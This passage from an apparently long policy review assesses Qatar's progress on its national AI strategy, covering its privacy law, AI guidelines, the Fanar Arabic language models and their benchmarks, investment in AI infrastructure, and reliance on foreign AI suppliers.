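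There is no public evidence that Qatar ever launched the data-pooling effort. The drafters were still calling for a coalition of small nations during the pandemic, but by then with the more modest goal of giving those nations a voice in global talks on data exchange.

### Privacy law and its enforcement

Qatar's privacy law, Law No. 13 of 2016, predates the strategy. It was the first national data protection law in the Arabian Gulf region, according to *Qatar*, an update by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The law covers personal data that organisations process electronically, but not data gathered for official statistics, as an official explained in Qatar News Agency's *Director of National Cyber Governance Affairs at NCSA Highlights Role of Qatar* (2023). The Qatar Financial Centre, a business zone with its own courts, has separate rules.

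The National Cyber Security Agency (NCSA) enforces the law and has issued detailed guidelines under it. PwC lists guidelines on breach notifications, privacy notices and records of processing, along with a template for assessing privacy risks. The GDPR has similar requirements. Qatar has therefore carried out the strategy's recommendation to build on existing privacy guidelines, although no published account shows that it did so because of the strategy.

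The agency has also begun to act against companies, with its privacy office announcing a decision against an information technology company in October 2024, according to The Peninsula's *NCSA issues decision regarding company in ICT sector* (2024). Decisions followed against companies in e-commerce, construction, trade and sport, the last of them reported in The Peninsula's *National Cyber Security Agency issues binding decision against sports company* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Data protection enforcement update Qatar* describes one case in which a company used a person's data without consent and avoided public censure partly because it cooperated. The reported cases concern consent and weak security, not AI, and none involves a government body.

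### AI guidelines and the search for a binding law

Three public bodies have issued guidelines specifically on AI. *FALQs* (Al-Khalifa, 2024), a Law Library of Congress blog post, describes those from the NCSA and Qatar Central Bank. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Qatar*, by the Qatari law firm Al Ansari Associate, covers the first of two documents from MCIT. The table compares the guidelines with the privacy law and the council's data regulations.

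| Rules | Date | Who they apply to | Binding? | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | 2016 | Organisations processing personal data, with exemptions for the state | Yes | People must be told how organisations use their data |
| NCSA guidelines | February 2024 | Organisations adopting AI | No | A general principle, alongside auditability |
| Central bank guideline | September 2024 | Licensed financial firms | Yes | Customers should be told the reasoning behind AI decisions that affect them |
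| National data regulations | By 2025 | Apparently government bodies | Apparently | Not mentioned in official accounts |
| MCIT's two guidelines | By May 2025 | Developers and users of AI | No | A general principle |

The central bank's guideline is the strictest. According to Al-Khalifa, a financial firm needs the bank's approval before it launches an AI system as a provider, makes a material change to one, or signs a contract for a high-risk system. It must also tell customers when they are dealing with AI and obtain their explicit consent to the risks. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) adds that firms should tell customers the reasoning behind AI decisions that affect them.

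However, the bank's definition of "high-risk" covers only systems that could seriously harm a firm's operations or the financial system. A lending model that wrongly rejects people of one nationality could do them great harm without threatening the lender, so the extra checks for high-risk systems might never apply to it. The duty to explain decisions may still help those customers.

Outside finance, the guidelines give organisations more choice. Organisations may pick the NCSA practices that suit them, according to Mondaq's *The National Cyber Security Agency launches guidelines for safe artificial intelligence use*. In QCAI's transplant example, the privacy law would protect the patients' records, and the NCSA and MCIT guidelines would encourage the hospital to make its algorithm explainable. Neither the law nor the guidelines specify how much the hospital must explain, or to whom.

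The recommendation on explainability has been partly carried out. The central bank has set a requirement for one industry, but no general guideline sets different levels of explainability for different types of decisions, which was the point of the proposal. A planned National AI Policy might set them. An AI-generated summary in GCC LexAI's *FINAL National AI Policy Executive Summary EN* (2025) refers to risk-based classes of AI and transparent decisions. According to the summary, the policy excludes institutions dealing with national security, so it would not cover the social media monitoring that QCAI proposed.

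Qatar has no general AI law. *MCIT unveils national policies to advance digital economy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the ministry put a draft of the National AI Policy out for public consultation in December 2025. MCIT's *Policies and reports* lists the policy as "upcoming", and it would not be a law even when final. In April 2026, members of the Shura Council, Qatar's legislature, called for clear legal frameworks and asked who would be liable for harm caused by AI, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar Shura Council debates AI governance and refers draft legislation to committees* (2026). They sent the matter to a committee.

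Qatar's binding rules on AI are narrow. Besides the central bank's guideline, a procedural directive governs the use of AI in cases before the Qatar International Court, according to Sultan Al-Abdulla & Partners' *Qatar International Court Issues Procedural Directive Regulating The Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The recommendation for an ethics and governance framework has been partly carried out. MCIT's guidelines provide general principles, but the rules QCAI wanted for policing and warfare do not appear to be public. MCIT links the guidelines to the strategy by listing both under its AI Committee.

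The last recommendation, to reconcile Qatari norms with international guidelines, has also been partly carried out. In Qatar News Agency's *MCIT Outlines Efforts to Establish Regulatory, Ethical Frameworks for AI Use*, MCIT presents its guidelines as respecting the cultural values of Qatari society. In the agency's *Communications Ministry Highlights Best Ethical Standards for Using Technology*, the AI Committee's chairman cites the work of UNESCO and the OECD as models for AI policy. Qatar has still not said publicly what happens when Qatari values and international guidelines conflict.

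In July 2026 Qatar's communications minister announced a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, according to Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE*. Hamad Bin Khalifa University launched the alliance to bring a wider range of cultural traditions into international rules on AI. The minister said the National AI Strategy guided Qatar's approach to AI, a more direct link than officials usually make. The alliance gives Qatar a plausible claim to leadership in AI ethics, but it is too new to have influenced any international rules.

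## Business, computing and home-grown AI

The strategy's fourth pillar, business, is about getting companies to use AI and attracting AI companies to Qatar. The fifth, research, sets out which AI systems the country should build for itself.

### Bringing AI to business

Qatar's gas producers, airline, banks and power companies are large enough to make good use of AI. QCAI wanted the government to offer businesses guidelines, money or technical advice to help them adopt it, and to direct start-up funds and incubators towards AI companies. Ministries would also adopt AI in their own services. This would benefit citizens quickly, and companies dealing with those services would feel the need to adopt AI too.

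The benefit to citizens is more plausible than the pressure on companies. A firm that renews a licence through a ministry's chatbot saves some time but does not have to change how it works.

The chapter makes four recommendations:

- The state should commit money to AI programmes in strategic industries such as oil and gas.
- It should create stable rules and incentives that attract AI companies from around the world.
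- It should develop and maintain advanced, resilient computing and internet connections.
- It should start or join international work on technical standards, such as how systems exchange data and how thoroughly developers test them, so that companies compete on equal terms.

### When to build and when to buy

QCAI's rule allows Qatar to buy an AI system unless the system meets a specific local need, Qatar could lead the world in it, or the country must control it. Any one of these conditions justifies building the system at home.

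The rule leaves out cost and quality. A foreign product may meet a local need better than a Qatari one, and for less money. The rule also treats an AI system as something a country either builds or buys whole, but a modern system combines chips, a general-purpose model, local data and a service for users, and each can come from a different country.

QCAI applied the rule to six areas. Arabic and transport (including the 2022 World Cup) have their own sections below. The case for building AI in Qatar varies among the other four.

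**National security** fits the rule best, because a foreign supplier of cyber defences could learn a country's weaknesses. QCAI wanted Qatar to build its own systems for detecting attacks and monitoring social media.

**Precision medicine** fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances. The Qatar Genome Project holds detailed genetic data on the population. Marriage between relatives is common in Qatar, which makes the data unusual and useful for finding inherited diseases. Qatar therefore has both a local need for precision medicine and an advantage in developing it. However, many diseases are too rare for a country with such a small population to study alone.

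**Food security** was urgent in 2019 because Saudi Arabia and other neighbours had been blockading Qatar since 2017. QCAI proposed AI simulations to plan for disrupted food supplies, and precision farming, which uses detailed data to set the water and fertiliser each crop gets. The simulations would contain sensitive information about Qatar's reserves, which is a good reason to build them in Qatar. QCAI named the Netherlands as a leader in precision farming, which suggests that Qatar could buy much of that technology.

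Oil and gas companies in Qatar have detailed operating data, which they could use to build software that predicts when equipment will fail. They could then sell that software abroad. Their advantage is limited because foreign energy companies are partners in Qatar's gas projects and have data from many other countries as well.

One of the chapter's three recommendations is to use Qatari expertise in areas like these to build products that could earn export revenue. Qai, the state's AI company, has partnered with Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), mainly through QCRI. HBKU says they will research trust in AI and look for ways to test and sell the results. QCRI also has a national cyber security research lab. Qatar has partly carried out the recommendation, as it has the expertise but the partnership's sales are still only planned.

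### From speech tools to Fanar

Arabic was the first of QCAI's focus areas and the one in which QCRI had achieved the most. By 2019 the institute had built a speech-to-text system used by the broadcaster Al Jazeera, a set of text-processing tools called Farasa, and an Arabic-to-English translator. Each did one job, while large language models can do all these jobs and many others. But those models need far more text, and Arabic makes up only about 0.5% of the web, compared with 46% for English.

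QCRI developed Fanar, Arabic for "lighthouse". It includes two language models, along with tools for speech, images and religious questions (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, *Fanar*, 2025). QCRI trained the first model, Fanar Star, from scratch. It has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The second, Fanar Prime, has 9 billion and is based on Gemma 2, a Google model that others can download and modify. QCRI trained both on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 40% of them Arabic. Software sent scientific and reasoning questions to Prime and most others to Star.

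For the second version of Fanar, from March 2026, the developers stopped training from scratch and instead continued training Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens of carefully chosen text. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar 2.0* that training a competitive model of the size they wanted from scratch would have far exceeded their computing budget.

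They made three versions of the model. The first learned from QCRI's best Arabic and English text, the second from a mixture that included educational web pages, and the third largely from English pages paired with Arabic translations by QCRI's own software. They then averaged the three, parameter by parameter:

final model = 0.6 × first + 0.2 × second + 0.2 × third

The averaged model scored better in Arabic than any of the three did alone. Its mean score on a set of Arabic tests was 66.6%, up from Gemma's 63.3%, while its English score barely changed. This stage of training took about 75,000 chip-hours, which would have occupied all 256 of QCRI's Nvidia H100 chips for about twelve days.

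### How good is Fanar?

QCRI compared the finished chatbot with Google's own chatbot version of Gemma 3 and with models from other Arab countries. The table shows scores out of 100 on five of the tests.

| Test | Fanar (27B) | Gemma 3 (Google, 27B) | ALLaM (Saudi Arabia, 7B) | Jais 2 (UAE, 70B) | Karnak (Egypt, 40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in Arabic (ArabicMMLU) | 74.7 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
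| Arabic language (AraLingBench) | 68.7 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Dialects (Belebele) | 86.8 | 85.5 | 77.2 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Arab cultural values (ACVA) | 82.7 | 80.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0 | 88.6 | 21.0 | 70.2 | 85.8 |

Fanar is a good Arabic model for its size, but these results do not make it the leading Arab model. It came first on dialects and cultural values, though it barely beat Jais 2 on dialects. ALLaM, with about a quarter of Fanar's parameters, beat it on the Arabic language test.

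Fanar's score on ArabicMMLU rose by 7.3 points between Fanar Prime and the new version. QCRI could have achieved about two-thirds of that gain by using Google's Gemma chatbot with no further training, and its own work added the remaining third. Fanar is also worse than Gemma at mathematics, so the adaptation may have weakened some of the model's abilities.

QCRI slightly overstates Fanar's results on Almieyar, a language test that QCRI developed. Abbas and colleagues write that Fanar had the top score in every category, but in their results Meta's Llama 3.3 beat it on morphology, the structure of words, by 77.2 to 67.7.

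The best evidence for building AI in Qatar comes from a smaller part of Fanar, a filter that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. QCRI tested it against other filters using the F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. WildGuard, a filter designed for English, scored 0.86 in English but only 0.57 in Arabic. QCRI's filter scored 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. A Qatari ministry that relied on an English filter would miss harmful answers or block harmless ones far more often in Arabic. But PolyGuard, another foreign filter, did about as well as QCRI's in Arabic, so a buyer who tested the products first could also have avoided the problem.

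QCRI's filter also scores answers for "cultural alignment", which foreign suppliers are unlikely to offer in the form Qatar wants. It treats some answers as safe but culturally misaligned, including a recipe for Caribbean rum cake and advice that a person may keep a distance from disapproving parents. Under this form of local control, a team sponsored by MCIT decides what counts as local culture. The people who rated the answers for QCRI often disagreed, so there may be no single set of norms for the filter to learn.

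Competitors have introduced new models since March. Abu Dhabi launched Jais 3 in October 2026, as Arafa (2026) reports in *Talking your language*. The same month, Alsuwaidi (2026), in *Falcon-Emirati*, presented another Abu Dhabi model, specialised in the Emirati dialect and culture. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, commissioned an Arabic model from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026).

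QCAI recommended that Qatar build Arabic applications for business and become the leading Arab nation in the field. Qatar has partly done this. Fanar's religious question-answering service has handled millions of queries and runs on the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline, but it is more a public service than a business product, and Qatar does not yet lead the Arab world in the field. Fanar is more closely linked to the strategy than the work on most other recommendations, because the institute that wrote the recommendation also built the model, with funding from MCIT.

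QCRI plans to train Fanar 3.0 from scratch, partly because it sees limits to what it can gain by adapting other companies' models with a small amount of text. That will require much more Arabic text and probably more computing power. Qatar seems to want help with Arabic AI. In November 2026 it urged Arab universities to contribute, according to *Qatar urges Arab universities to put Arabic at the heart of AI* (Varghese, 2026).

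### AI at the World Cup

Qatar was building roads, a metro, a port and an airport when QCAI wrote the strategy, and could include AI in them from the start. QCAI expected AI to help with the logistics of the World Cup and improve the event for fans in the stadiums and at home. It wanted Qatar to use the tournament to test ideas that would still be useful afterwards.

The best-known AI at the tournament was FIFA's semi-automated offside system. Cameras under the stadium roof tracked the players' limbs, a sensor in the ball recorded each kick, and software alerted the video referees to a possible offside. FIFA had tested the system in Qatar at the 2021 Arab Cup, and organisers used the technology there again at the Asian Cup in early 2024. Qatar's organisers watched all eight stadiums from one control centre in Doha and used software to help monitor the crowds.

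Qatar has partly carried out the recommendation. It served as a testing ground, and the offside technology stayed in use. But FIFA and its suppliers own that technology, so Qatar gained less than it would have from its own system. Crowd monitoring is closer to what QCAI intended, because a city can use it long after a tournament.

### Cloud regions, Qai and the announced billions

Microsoft opened a cloud region in Qatar in 2022, and Google followed in 2023. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where a provider runs the computing services it rents out. With these regions, Qatari organisations can use both companies' services while keeping their data in the country.

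In December 2025 the state launched its own AI company, Qai, as a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Qatar's Government Communications Office links the company to Qatar National Vision 2030 in *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*. The same month, Qai and the investment company Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad (Brookfield, 2025). That sum matches the low end of an estimate, cited in the 2019 strategy, that technology companies worldwide spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016.

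The $20 billion is an announced total, not money already spent. The venture's main project in Qatar is an Integrated Compute Center to give more organisations access to powerful computers, according to the trade magazine OGN. *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (Gulf Times, 2026) reports that Qai is also installing AI chips with MEEZA, a Qatari data centre company.

The venture will help fund a data centre of more than one gigawatt at Drax power station in northern England, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). Brookfield and Qai will together invest £2.5 billion, but the only published source for that figure is a one-line wire report on a Chinese financial website, 东方财富网's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026). The wealth fund has invested again in the American AI company Anthropic, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA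 doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

Such investments fit the strategy's aim of owning some of the future "means of production". They could bring Qatar income when gas revenues fall, but a data centre in Yorkshire does little to help Qatari start-ups.

Qatar has partly carried out the recommendations on investment and computing. The state has committed large sums, but mostly to computing and shares in AI companies, whereas QCAI had asked for programmes in strategic industries such as gas. Businesses can now rent computing inside Qatar, but the team building the national language model had only 256 chips, too few to train a competitive model from scratch.

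Qatar has partly carried out the recommendation on rules and incentives. The government's $2.5 billion package is one incentive. Gulf Times' *Invest Qatar deal to build home-grown AI expertise* (2026) reports that Invest Qatar, the state's investment promotion agency, has partnered with the Silicon Valley company Brain Co to speed up the use of AI. Brookfield plans to open an office in Doha, according to La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026). But the National AI Policy is still a draft, so foreign companies cannot be sure which rules they will face.

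The one on standards has too, though only just. The Global Alliance for AI Ethics does not deal with the technical standards QCAI listed. QCRI has made a more practical contribution by publishing tests for Arabic AI, including the first public one for transcribing long recordings. Other developers can use these tests to compare their systems, which helps create the level playing field QCAI wanted.

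### The case for and against foreign suppliers

The government has relied heavily on American companies to bring AI into its own work. MCIT's GovAI programme helps public bodies adopt AI, and many civil servants now use Microsoft's Copilot. Scale AI signed a five-year agreement with the government in 2025 and has since helped build the schools' Smart Assistant and the state's planning system. The company has also agreed with Qatar Foundation, a state-backed non-profit, to set up a regional AI centre, train students and study AI ethics in relation to Arabic, according to Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026).

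Aref al-Tamimi, who manages QCRI's cyber security lab, gave an example of the risk in Varghese's *Expert cautions against foreign AI dependence* (2026). In June 2026, he said, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone for nineteen days. A hospital or ministry that relied on them would have had no warning and no way to appeal. Qatar's shares in Anthropic would not have helped, because a shareholder cannot overrule a government.

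Fanar offers protection against this kind of interruption because QCRI runs it on its own computers, and Google cannot switch off a copy of Gemma that QCRI has already downloaded. Abbas and colleagues claim "no dependency on external AI providers", which is true of running the model but not of making it. The chips and the underlying model are American. QCRI also used Google's Gemini to translate training examples and OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill in missing details about poems. If the United States restricted chip exports, or Google stopped releasing its models, Qatar could keep using the current Fanar but would struggle to build a better one.

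The case for buying foreign models is also strong. The best are far more capable than anything Qatar could train with 256 chips, and a civil servant who needs help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from a weaker local product. Foreign models can do well even in Arabic. When QCRI asked two linguists to rate AI-written poems, GPT-4o, by then an old model, beat Fanar's specialist poetry model on three of four criteria. Al-Tamimi himself recommends a mixture of commercial, open-source and domestic systems, so that losing one would not stop essential work.

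Buying Copilot for routine office work is reasonable under QCAI's rule. The planning system is harder to justify because it can combine data from across the government, which looks like something Qatar should control. Working with Scale AI could still satisfy the rule if the state owned the software, kept the data and had staff able to run the system without the company. The cloud regions are a similar case. They keep data in Qatar, but American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so the operator of a data centre matters more than its location for the most sensitive government data.
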